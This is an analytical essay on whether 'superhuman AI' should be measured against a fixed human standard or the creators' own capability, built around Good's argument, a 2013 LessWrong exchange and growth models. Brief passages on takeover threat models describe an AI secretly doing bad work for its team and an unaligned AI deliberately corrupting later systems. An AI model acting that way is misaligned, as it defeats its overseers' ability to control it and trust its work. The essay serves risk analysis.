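# Defining superhuman AI: a fixed human standard or the level of its creators

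## What the two standards are and why they can disagree

A superhuman AI is a computer system whose abilities exceed those of human beings. Writers often mean general ability rather than skill at a single game or exam, so the term is close in meaning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Both terms compare a machine with people, but people differ in their talent, schooling, tools and the century they live in. Anyone who calls a system superhuman has therefore chosen some of them as the standard, often without saying which.

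A fixed standard compares an AI with human ability at a stated date, which does not change afterwards. A creator-relative standard compares it with the capability of its builders when they built it. The choice makes little difference if the builders are no more capable than people were at the stated date. It matters when the builders improve, which is the aim of intelligence amplification (IA), the raising of human cognitive capability by biological means, implants, training or tools. Tools are the most familiar of these. Licklider's essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis* anticipated a close partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. *AI as IA* (2025) is about AI as a means of human enhancement, and on that view a programmer who uses the present AI to help build the next one is already an amplified creator.

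A self-modifying AI may also improve by changing its own code, training or design. If each improvement makes it better at producing the next one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe how this loop might run through a whole field, with AI systems speeding up AI research, which yields faster, more capable and more numerous systems that speed up the research again. Such growth can be hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the quantity. They add that in finite systems, frictions typically flatten the curve long before it approaches infinity, though nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research. A rapid rise in capability through this process is called an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM" in internet forum slang.

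### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The best-known statement of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument takes up only a few lines, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes before giving them a formal version:

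1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, and therefore at designing machines.
3. So it could design better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion follows, which leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

Good added that the conclusion holds only if the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers leaves out this condition, but flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints it.

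The third step is the uncertain one, because the definition guarantees only that the machine designs better than "any man", while an explosion requires it to design something better than itself. Whether the first ability leads to the second depends on who "any man" refers to.

Suppose Good meant the people of his own day, and the machine's builders, some decades later, are much better designers than anyone was in 1965. A machine that out-designs everyone from 1965 meets his definition and can produce designs that nobody from 1965 could have produced. But its own design may already be one of those. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't guarantee that the machine can improve on its builders' work, so the intelligence explosion does not follow from it.

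If he meant people at any time, past or future, the phrase covers the builders and the third step holds. But then nobody could confirm that a machine had met the definition, since the cleverest person may not have been born yet. The standard also rises with every advance in human ability. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which people could reach superintelligent performance at any task by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task.

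If "any man" means the machine's designers, the standard is much lower, but the argument still works. A machine that is better at design than its designers can produce something better than the best they could produce. Their best is at least as good as the machine itself, because they designed it, so the machine can produce something better than itself. Chalmers's restatement includes the condition this reasoning depends on, "if it is itself designed by humans". Only skill at design matters here, so a machine could meet this standard and still be worse than humans at other tasks, such as writing poetry.

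Good probably saw no need to choose between the two standards. Chalmers reports that he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had guessed 1978. In so short a time, the cleverest people alive and the cleverest people available to build the machine would be much the same. The 1962 essay's main scenario was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought it unlikely that machine intelligence had a ceiling, but he allowed that it might, and that the ceiling might last only until "artificially-bred human geniuses" attacked the problem. Those geniuses would be creators far above the people of 1962, and the definition he published three years later does not specify whether their machine would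 have to surpass them or only everybody else.

### Four quantities

Four letters make the disagreement easier to follow.

- R is the fixed human reference level.
- C is the creators' capability at a given time.
- A is the AI's capability at that time.
- T is the self-improvement threshold, the lowest capability at which a system can make useful improvements to its own design and continue doing so.

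Under the fixed standard, an AI is superhuman when its ability (A) is greater than a fixed human reference level (R). Under the creator-relative standard, it surpasses its creators when A is greater than their level (C). The two standards disagree whenever A falls between R and C.

If creators have raised themselves to twice the old human level and build an AI at exactly the old level, the AI is human-level by the fixed standard but half as capable as its creators. If they instead build an AI at 1.5 times the old level, it is superhuman by the fixed standard but still less capable than everyone who worked on it. A 2013 dispute on the forum LessWrong concerned a gap of this kind.

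Conversely, an AI can beat its makers without being superhuman. Good said in 1962 that programs had produced some geometry proofs better than any their programmers would have thought of, but that programs had so far shown little original thought.

The arithmetic depends on the assumption that capability lies on a single scale, which Chalmers openly adopts as a simplification. Genewein and colleagues appeal to the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance across all computable tasks with simpler tasks weighted more heavily, but only as informal grounding for the idea of a continuum. Nobody has a scale that gives "twice as capable" an exact meaning for both people and machines, but the example only requires that they can be ranked by capability.

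Neither comparison determines T. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes a passage in which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote of a threshold in machine improvement after which "the world will not be the same", and admitted that it was hard to say how close it was. In the example, if T were 0.8, the machine at level 1 could begin improving itself even though its makers are twice as capable. If T were 1.7, a machine at 1.5 could not, even though it is superhuman by the fixed human standard. Good's argument describes one way for a machine to be past T, which is to design better than its own designers, but it does not show that this is the only way.

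Threat models of AI catastrophe depend on these comparisons. In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage to take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places this passage among the early arguments about AI risk. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) warn that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value. The relevant human abilities in such a scenario are those of the people who would have to notice the danger and stop it, with whatever enhancements and tools they have by then. If A is above R but below C, the makers still have an advantage that a comparison with R would hide. They lose that advantage once A is above C, however the machine compares with people of some earlier date. A machine below its makers but past T may not stay below them. Enhanced makers may also be a small group, able to handle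 a machine that the rest of humanity could not resist, so judging the safety of everyone else requires a comparison with ordinary people as well.

### What a definition has to specify

Calling an AI human-level or superhuman requires specifying which humans it is compared with, at what date, with which tools and at what cost.

Whether a test result counts as better than human can depend on which humans are used for comparison. *Superhuman?*, a 2024 essay from One Useful Thing, cites a reanalysis of GPT-4's American bar exam results that put it in the 69th percentile of all candidates but the 48th percentile of those who passed. Good's phrase "any man however clever" sets the standard at the best individual, which is a lower bar than the best team. In a survey of AI experts in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about machines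 that could do most human professions at least as well as "a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is.

Their survey also doesn't date its human standard. Respondents could name any year from 2012 to 5000, and the median answer for a 90% chance of such a machine was 2075. Under the survey's wording, the machine could be as good as a typical worker of 2012 or of 2075. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion series, gives farming as an example of the same problem. Almost everyone once worked in farming, and machines have since taken over most of that work. A tractor might therefore count as human-level AI if the term means replacing most people in the jobs they used to have.

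Tools make it harder to compare AI with people fairly. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing an AI as a whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that the same model then looks more intelligent with better software around it, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. To address this, they propose giving the human participants the same tools as the AI.

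AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, begins its discussion of "human-level" by asking whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would count. In common usage the phrase can mean matching a human at any cost and speed, or replacing a human at a human price. AI Impacts finds both meanings useful. The first matters for how people will react to such a machine and whether it might seize resources illicitly. The second matters for jobs, economic growth and whether legitimate AI development ramps up into an intelligence explosion.

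AI Impacts points out that human skills are diverse and that machines acquire them unevenly. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, then by the time a machine's weakest skill reaches that level, many of its others will be far past it. The first human-level system is therefore likely to be superhuman in many respects. Genewein and colleagues expect the same of the first AGI, because current models already exceed people in many ways without being general enough. A single value of A does not capture this unevenness, since a machine equal to its makers overall could be far ahead of them at designing AI, or far behind.

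Recent definitions cover the four items unevenly. The table below includes the two Google DeepMind papers and *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which requires a superintelligent agent to beat groups of experts by a statistically significant margin in every tested family of tasks and to meet further conditions on self-improvement.

| Definition | Which humans | Date | Tools | Cost |
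|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence | Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working ten years on one task | 2010, for technology and culture | Those of 2010 | No price; the AI should also be some ten times faster |
| Burnell and colleagues, human baseline for AGI | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | None given | The same as the AI's | None given |
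| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, superintelligence | Groups of experts, or the best automated systems | None given | The same infrastructure | The same price caps |

Only Genewein and colleagues fix the human standard at a specific year, because better technology and education make people more capable and turn the human threshold into "a moving target". Limiting the experts to the tools of 2010 also stops them from building a superintelligence and handing it the task. For AGI, they use the median of "today's humans", so their report contains two fixed standards with different dates. They also considered calling a system superintelligent once human help no longer improved its results, but set that definition aside, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete.

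The baseline in Burnell and colleagues' test would change with the general population, not with the AI's creators, since anyone repeating the test in 2040 would presumably recruit adults of that year and give them the tools then available. The Kardashev-style scale could change faster, because it allows the best existing machines to take the place of the experts. None of the three compares an AI with the people who built it.

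Some writers would stop comparing AI with people altogether. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people vary too much in education and access to tools, and that no fixed budget of resources makes their performance comparable. This is a fair objection to the phrase "human-level" on its own, and specifying the four items partly answers it. The paper also objects that people are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense, since they fail at large sums that machines do easily. This counts against using human level to define generality, but people need not be general problem-solvers for us to compare a machine's skill at design with that of its designers. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks. That would help to track A, but finding out whether an AI has overtaken its makers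 still requires measuring the makers.

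## The 2013 exchange on LessWrong

The dispute took place in the comments on a post of 27 September 2013 by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit working on the safety of advanced AI. The post is part of his series *AI Risk and Opportunity* and is about intelligence amplification and Friendly AI, MIRI's name for an AI whose goals are safe for humanity and stay safe as it modifies itself.

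Muehlhauser asked whether enhancing people first would make a safe AI more likely. He thought it would if only a large team with IQs above 200 could build Friendly AI, while researchers with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unfriendly one through a few more decades of trial and error with plenty of computing power. He doubted that this was the case, because he thought the second group could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they weren't racing against the easier, unfriendly kind. If they failed, he thought it would probably be for lack of philosophical skill. His main concern was that powerful enhancements would spread widely and speed up science and the economy in general, and he leaned tentatively towards the view that slower growth gives Friendly AI a better chance. One reader objected that he should instead compare how often each team would wrongly believe it had succeeded.

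### The argument, move by move

Two commenters argued about a possibility that the post had left out. Here, "the opener" is the commenter who started the thread, and "the replier" is the one who responded.

The opener suggested that if people enhanced themselves first, nobody might ever develop a superhuman AGI. This assumed that an AGI below human level poses very little risk, and that every gain in human ability raises the level an AI must reach to count as human-level. If amplifying human ability also proved easier than building AGI, it would pay so much better that research towards superhuman AGI would make no economic sense. AI would still improve faster than before, but more slowly than people. The opener made a similar case about whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a person's brain. The economist Robin Hanson had written about economies full of such copies,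 but the opener expected hardware owners to run a few excellent minds very fast, so that a small number of highly enhanced workers would occupy most of the machines.

The replier said that "superhuman AI" has a fixed reference, "your average rationalist computer scientist circa 2013". (On LessWrong, a "rationalist" is someone who practises the habits of reasoning that the forum promotes.) The replier argued that if humans can write an AGI, the first superhuman one could understand and modify its own source code, and an intelligence explosion would follow. If they can't, there is nothing to discuss. The replier therefore had little interest in the speed of amplification in either case. But the replier then said the decisive moment comes when an AGI that can rewrite itself is "more capable than its creators at the time of its inception", which is the creator-relative standard.

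The opener quoted the slip back and replied that 2013 seemed an arbitrary date. To the opener, it made more sense to use the human level when someone builds the AGI. The speed of amplification then matters a great deal, because it determines how capable the creators are. If amplification outpaces AI, no AGI ever passes its creators. An AGI that starts below them also couldn't "FOOM" from their point of view, because they would be advancing faster than it was and could develop a better AI in less time than it would need to improve itself. People would go through the intelligence explosion first, though it wouldn't feel like one to them.

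In a last comment, the replier apologised for "careless phrasing" but kept the fixed standard, arguing that self-improvement requires some objective minimum of ability. A chimpanzee lacks that ability and a researcher of 2013 is assumed to have it, so the minimum lies somewhere between them. Nobody understands intelligence well enough to say where, so people use their own level as a reference. Anything smarter than they are could start improving itself. In the replier's view, human level is sufficient for self-improvement but not necessary, and making people smarter does not raise the minimum.

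They also disagreed about which technology would arrive first. The replier saw AI as a solvable software problem and thought that existing data centres could run a self-improving "artificial scientist". Amplification on a comparable scale, the replier argued, would need molecular nanotechnology or a way of moving minds onto computers, both at least several decades off. The person who started the exchange saw no reason why a software problem should be easier than one in biology or engineering, and thought there were more routes to amplification than to AI. This disagreement was about forecasting, so settling it would not show whether the definition was a good one.

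### Whether human level is sufficient

The replier argued that if some people of 2013 can build an AGI, then an AGI with the same abilities can build one too, and can use the same skill to improve its own design. In the terms introduced earlier, if people at R can build an AGI, then T is no higher than R.

This inference fails if only enhanced people can build an AGI. Suppose researchers at the 2013 level would never manage it, their amplified successors do, and the first machine they build has roughly the abilities of a 2013 researcher. That machine is as capable as people who could not have built it, and the replier has given no reason to think it can improve itself. Perhaps it can, since revising a finished design is often easier than inventing one. But T may also be higher than R, in which case the machine would meet the fixed standard and get no better until its makers worked on it again.

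The replier had called the question moot if humans are not smart enough to write an AGI. That would be true if human ability were fixed, but the scenario under discussion involved amplification, which may later make people smart enough. In the last comment, the replier loosened the premise further, assuming only that some people can create a more powerful intelligence through AGI or IA. A chemist who develops a drug that makes people smarter fits that description without knowing how to program an AGI.

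Muehlhauser credited Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, with a point that makes the difficulty worse. Amplification may make designers' understanding more important in AI development, relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge. An AGI from enhanced designers would then depend more on ideas that unenhanced people can't follow, and a machine with only unenhanced abilities would have more trouble with its own design. Muehlhauser thought the effect was probably real but too small to change the final outcome.

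The inference is stronger if unenhanced people can build an AGI, but even then it depends on how they do it. The unfriendly AI in Muehlhauser's post would result from decades of trial and error. People who find a working design that way may not know why it works, and an AI that only matches their ability wouldn't know either. It could repeat their search if it had access to its own code and about as much computing power and time as they used. But it would be repeating the work of a whole research field, whereas the replier's standard is one average computer scientist.

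In a sceptical Econlib post from 2013, published the same month as the LessWrong thread, the writer argues against the idea of self-improvement. He or she says that high-IQ adults don't get smarter over the years, even if they devote their lives to studying intelligence, and doubts that anyone else can. This only slightly weakens the replier's case, because although nobody can rewrite their own brain, programmers can rewrite an AI's code, and so could an AI with the same skill. It weakens the opener's case more, because that scenario requires people to do what these experts have failed to do.

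The Econlib writer also argues that self-reinforcing processes level off, so each gain in intelligence would be smaller than the one before. A system past T must be able to keep improving, but an AGI might make one useful change to its code and then be unable to find another. Even if all its premises are true, the replier's argument establishes only the first change. The replier wrote that "we can be sure", whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon had written more cautiously a year earlier of "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI.

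The phrase the replier took back would have given a better condition, for the same reason that Good's argument works when "any man" means the machine's designers. An AGI that is at least as good at designing AI as its creators were, and has similar resources, can repeat their work. So reaching the level of its creators (C) is enough for at least a first round of self-improvement, whether or not those creators are enhanced. Reaching R is enough only if people at R could have built the machine. The replier is still right that neither is necessary, because a machine might be able to improve itself while well below both.

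### Where the threshold might be

People disagree about how large the gap in intelligence is between a chimpanzee and a researcher. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes an argument that its author found convincing on first hearing. According to this argument, the gap between a mouse and a chimp is immense, and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial by comparison. An AI might therefore reach mouse level in 2020, chimp level in 2030, average human level on the first day of 2040 and Einstein's level the next day.

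If AI did follow that timetable and T were just above the chimpanzee, a machine could start improving itself almost ten years before anyone would call it human-level. If T were close to the researcher, the same machine would go from ordinary human ability to self-improvement in about a day. The difference matters greatly to anyone hoping for a warning, but the replier's position, "sufficient but not necessary", is compatible with both cases.

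The objection that 2013 is an arbitrary date is partly fair. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call the human level of intelligence an evolutionary accident, "a small basecamp on a vast mountain side". The level at which machines can begin to improve themselves had no influence on the level of ability that humans evolved. The only connection between R and T is the assumption that people at R can build an AGI.

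Still, the replier's use of the date was reasonable. People in 2013 knew more about their own abilities than about those of enhanced people who didn't exist yet, so their own level was a natural upper limit for T. If that limit is correct, it will still be correct in 2050, however capable people have become by then. It may turn out to be far too high if somebody finds that much weaker systems can improve themselves.

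The minimum that the replier's last comment calls "objective" is objective only for a given design. Some designs are easier to improve than others, so the creators can raise or lower the minimum through what they choose to build. Enhanced creators might build a machine so intricate that only someone at their level could revise it. They might also build one to be easy to revise, and it could then start out worse than people at most things.

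*What Russell's Paradox Can Tell Us About Human-Level*, a later LessWrong post, makes a more radical objection to the fixed standard. It claims that human intelligence is unbounded and self-referential, so nobody can fully specify it, and that "human-level intelligence" is as incoherent as the set of all sets in mathematics. Whether or not the comparison holds, the replier doesn't need a full specification. To use the researchers of 2013 as an upper limit on T, the replier only needs to know whether they can build an AGI.

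Two weeks before Muehlhauser's post, his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had finished revising *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that bears on what both commenters were missing. Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side in the debate should write down its return on investment curve, which relates the cognitive work put into improving an intelligence to the resulting improvement, and state which versions of its view the historical record rules out. People had already offered hominid evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs as evidence, but disagreed about how to read them. With such a curve, the commenter who replied could have said something about where self-improvement becomes self-sustaining, and the commenter who opened the exchange could have said how fast people and machines would each improve, instead of relying on which problem was easier.

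### Self-improvement and overtaking

The person who opened the exchange conflated two claims: that an AGI below its creators' level cannot improve itself, and that it cannot catch up with them. An AGI that has passed T can improve itself while its creators are still ahead. The opener partly admitted this by saying that the AGI could not FOOM "from the perspective of its creators", which describes how its growth would look to people who were growing faster.

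Suppose the creators could develop a better AI sooner than the AI could improve itself. That would be a good reason for them to do the work, but the best available AI would still improve, and probably faster if it worked on the problem too. If it began below T, the creators' work may take it past that level. They would also be using some of their lead in ability to build the thing most likely to end that lead.

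The opener's other reason was that the creators would be advancing faster than their AGI, because with equal effort the easier problem will see more progress. But a lead at the start is poor evidence about later growth rates, since amplification could be easier for the first few decades and harder afterwards. The replier rightly pointed out that amplification has to work with biological brains until someone can replace neurons or move minds onto computers, while an AI can use faster hardware as soon as engineers make it. If emulation arrived, people could use the faster hardware too, and who ended up ahead would again be uncertain, depending on numbers that neither commenter supplied.

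The two comparisons, of A with T and of A with C, combine in four ways.

| | AI below its creators (A < C) | AI above its creators (A > C) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI below the threshold (A < T)** | It improves only when its creators improve it | It has overtaken them but cannot keep improving on its own |
| **AI above the threshold (A > T)** | It improves itself while they are still ahead, and may or may not catch up | It improves itself and they have lost their lead |

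The replier was asking which row an AI is in, and the opener was asking which column, so both could be right about a machine that rewrites its own code but never reaches its creators' level. The top right cell is possible even though matching the creators at AI design is normally enough for self-improvement. A machine could surpass its creators overall and still be worse than they are at designing AI, or it could make a few improvements to its design and find no more.

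Both columns compare overall ability, which can hide weak spots. *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes an AI that plays a game far better than human masters but still makes some moves that the masters can see are wrong. Similarly, an AI that has overtaken its creators overall might still make some mistakes they can catch, and one that is still behind them overall might beat them at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers.

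Creators may also improve unevenly. Others in the thread pointed out that more intelligence does not automatically bring more rationality, and Muehlhauser wasn't confident that philosophical skill rises with IQ beyond about 140. Enhanced creators could stay well ahead of their AI in engineering but be no better than people were in 2013 at noticing that they had given it the wrong goals.

The opener's first assumption, that a subhuman AGI poses minimal risk, is most plausible for a machine less capable than ordinary people. Under the creator-relative standard, "subhuman" also covers machines far more capable than anyone alive in 2013, as long as their creators are more capable still. Perhaps the creators could control such a machine, but in the opener's emulation scenario only a few workers are highly enhanced. The scenario sounds safe largely because "subhuman" changes meaning between the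 assumption and the conclusion.

Another commenter under the same post proposed an AI whose only goal would be to raise the intelligence of a chosen group of people, all at about the same rate, with a penalty for any plan that would make the AI smarter than they were, even temporarily. The commenter conceded that the AI would have to be superhuman to some degree before it could start, so the rule could only be approximate, and the AI should favour plans that keep the difference small. The proposal uses both standards, because the AI must start somewhat above present-day people (R) and then stay as close as it can to the level of the people it is enhancing, who take the place of the creators in the comparison.

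Another reply raised a problem that would remain even if the rule worked. Making a mind far more intelligent seems much harder if its goals must stay intact. To avoid damaging them, the AI would need a technical definition of human goals, which is a large part of the Friendly AI problem that amplification was supposed to make easier. Without one, people could keep up with their AI throughout the process and still end up with different goals.

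## What happens if the creators are being enhanced as well

The person who started the 2013 thread claimed that an AGI would never overtake creators who enhance themselves fast enough. Whether that is right depends on growth rates, which neither commenter gave. The following model illustrates this with arbitrary numbers.

In the earlier example, creators at twice the ordinary human level build an AI at the ordinary level. If R is 100, then C = 200 and A = 100. From the day they finish it, both the creators and the AI improve.

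### Steady growth

Suppose first that the AI grows exponentially at a rate a and its creators at a rate c. After t years the AI is at 100 × e^(at) and the creators are at 200 × e^(ct). If a is greater than c, the AI overtakes them after

ln(C/A) / (a − c) years,

where C and A are the starting values. If a is equal to c or smaller, it never does.

If a = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the AI grows by about 65% a year and its creators by about 22%. The AI catches up with them after 2.3 years, when both are at about 317. Under the fixed standard, it has been superhuman for that entire time.

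With a = 0.2 and c = 0.3, the AI falls further behind its creators every year. It still passes ten times R after 11.5 years, when its creators are at about 6,300. This is the future the opener refers to, in which nobody ever builds a superhuman AGI, even though it includes a machine ten times as capable as an ordinary person at the starting date.

The time the AI needs to catch up grows only with the logarithm of the creators' head start. In the first example, doubling the head start from twofold to fourfold adds 2.3 years, and a hundredfold head start would last about 15 years. Raising the creators' growth rate from 0.2 to 0.45 has nearly as much effect as that hundredfold head start, since the AI then needs 14 years to catch up, and at a rate of 0.5 it never does.

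### Growth that speeds up

Exponential growth assumes that a more capable system improves at the same percentage rate as a less capable one. Recursive self-improvement might do better than that. Let the AI gain 0.005 × A² points a year. At 100 this is 50 points a year, or 50%, much like the first example. At 200 it is 200 points a year, or 100%. The solution is

A = 100 / (1 − t/2),

which goes to infinity at two years. Creators who keep growing at 0.3 lose their lead after about 1.3 years.

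If the creators follow the same law, their level is 200 / (1 − t), which goes to infinity after one year, when the AI has only reached 200. Until then, the AI stays exactly one year behind its creators, but the gap in capability grows without limit. The creators start out twice as capable as the AI, and are three times as capable after six months and thirteen times as capable after eleven.

Here the head start decides the outcome only because both sides get identical returns on their capability. If the AI's coefficient were above 0.01 instead of 0.005, the AI would reach infinity first despite starting at half its creators' level. The opener's case therefore holds only if the creators are ahead and improvements to people raise capability about as much, and about as quickly, as improvements to software.

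### How long one round of improvement takes

The equations above also assume that every gain feeds back into the next one immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines what happens without that assumption. His central quantity is the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. An AI can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but a better method of pretraining takes months to produce a new model, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

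Ord shows that growth in discrete steps reaches infinity by a finite date only if the steps shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the gains add up without limit. He illustrates this with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which machines take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. This could not happen if every step took at least, say, a month, however large the gain from each step.

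Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A minimum generation time doesn't make an AI harmless, because growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. In the illustration, the minimum stops the AI's level from becoming infinite and delays the point at which the AI overtakes its creators. The next table keeps the AI's growth law of 0.005 × A² and the creators' growth at 0.3, but adds the AI's gains only at the end of each round.

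| Length of one round | AI overtakes its creators after | AI's level after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1.3 years | Infinite |
| Three months | 1.75 years | 536 |
| One year | 3 years | 263 |
| Two years | 6 years | 200 |

The effect is greater if the two sides have different generation times. Suppose both again follow the law of 0.005 times the square of their level, but the AI collects its gains every three months and the creators only every 25 years, roughly the time an embryo takes to become a researcher. The AI passes 200 after fifteen months, while its creators are still at 200, waiting for their first improvement. The head start and the returns are the same as in the case without delays, which the creators won, so the delays alone make them lose.

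Even without explosive growth, an AI that improved by a steady 5% every three months would pass these creators in under four years. If they had started a hundred times ahead, it would still pass them in year 24, before their first improvement arrived.

Ord gives reasons to doubt that creators could measure both growth rates early on and know whether they were going to stay ahead. He thinks it plausible that capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research, then speeds up as AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter, settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off. Creators who compared growth rates in the first phase would learn little about the second. He also argues that returns measured over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, since what happens outside the range may reverse the result. Among other things, he suggests that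 regulators require frontier AI companies to report their generation times.

It also matters whether the AI's improvement levels off. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, of the current kind of algorithm and of the available training data. Suppose the AI in the first example (0.5 against 0.2) hits a ceiling at 1,000. It overtakes its creators after 2.3 years, stops improving after 4.6 and falls behind them again after 8, provided they are still free to enhance themselves.

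Some of these results depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent. The order of two competitors is the same on both scales, and so is the date when one passes the other. But multiples such as "half as capable as its makers" and "ten times R" depend on how the illustration assigns numbers, and another equally reasonable scale would give different ones.

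### Creators who use the AI

The discussion so far has assumed that the creators and the AI improve separately. In practice the creators would use the AI, which makes it harder to say when it has surpassed them. A team that has the AI can give it every task it does better, which in the extreme case is all of them, and do the rest themselves. The team is therefore never weaker than the AI, and if the creators' level includes their tools, A can never be greater than C. Genewein and colleagues closed this loophole by limiting their experts to the tools of 2010.

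In the example with rates of 0.5 and 0.2, people determine the team's level for the first 2.3 years. After that the AI determines it, and the team's growth rate jumps from 0.2 to 0.5. From then on the team would do equally well without the people, even though nothing has surpassed the team. A definition that doesn't capture this change is not much use for deciding who is in charge.

Even the claim that the team is never weaker than the AI alone assumes that the people can tell which tasks the AI does better and that the AI does them properly when asked. The team will do worse than the AI alone if the people keep overruling it on tasks it does better, or if it secretly does bad work for them.

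"Surpassing the creators" therefore needs a rule about which tools count. *AI as IA*, by Alexandre Erler and Vincent Müller, offers two candidates. The first is the usual distinction between tools and enhancements. A calculator is a tool because it gives its user the right answer without making them better at arithmetic. By the same reasoning, an AI that writes a programmer's code does not raise the creators' level, C. The second is the extended mind thesis, a disputed philosophical view that outside objects can become part of a person's mind. The philosopher Andy Clark requires that the object be reliably at hand, that its user accept what it tells them more or less automatically, and that its information be easy to get when needed. An AI assistant could meet all three conditions. It would then be part of its creators' minds, so it could not surpass them.

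For safety, this second rule has things backwards, since people who accept an AI's answers without checking them are the easiest to deceive. Erler and Müller discuss the worry that people who hand their reasoning over to a machine will lose the ability to do it themselves. If that happened to the creators, the AI could overtake them under the first rule without getting any better, because that rule counts only their unaided ability.

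What C should include depends on the question being asked. If the question is whether the AI can repeat its makers' work and so begin improving itself, C should include everything they used to build it, including older AI systems. The new AI did not exist yet, so it isn't on both sides of the comparison. If the question is whether the makers can control the AI, C should include only the tools that would still work for them if the AI turned against them. That excludes the AI and its copies, and possibly any system it helped to train. Ord warns that one unaligned AI in the improvement loop could deliberately corrupt every later system.

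### How fast people can be enhanced

Embryo selection is the biological method with the most data behind it. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually have several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and compute a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by an average of 11.5 points compared with choosing at random.

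Later estimates are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based mainly on data from 2016 and 2017, puts the upper limit for this kind of score at 9 points. The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at 6, which is less than the typical 8-point difference between one person's results on two tests taken a month apart.

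The disagreement is almost entirely about how good the scores can get. All three figures fit the same formula:

expected gain = i × 15 × √(v/2).

Here i is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group exceeds the average (1.54 for a group of ten), 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of people's differences in IQ that the score accounts for. The formula divides by two because only half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings.

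| Estimate | Share explained (v) | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied by their figures) | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, upper limit | 33% | 9 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts*, upper limit | 14% | 6 points |

The blog post's upper limit for existing scores, 4.9%, comes from a large study of siblings, so it is the most relevant of the three to a choice between siblings. With that figure, the formula gives 3.6 points. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, published in December 2025, reports a better score that accounts for 12% of the differences in general cognitive ability at age 25. That would mean 5.7 points if the score worked as well between siblings as in the population, but scores for cognitive traits often work less well between siblings.

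Real patients would gain less, because ten usable embryos is an optimistic number and the best one may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points for two groups of IVF patients, using the polygenic scores available in 2016. Additional embryos bring diminishing returns, and it takes about a thousand to double the gain from ten.

Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, notes that clinics already offer parents scores to help them pick embryos deemed "intelligent", although much about the results is uncertain, and recommends that policymakers consider a ban. Evidence from actual embryos is scarce and mostly about disease. In September 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared selection by breast cancer risk score with the usual grading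 of embryo quality. The embryos picked by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in their score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would change a child's health.

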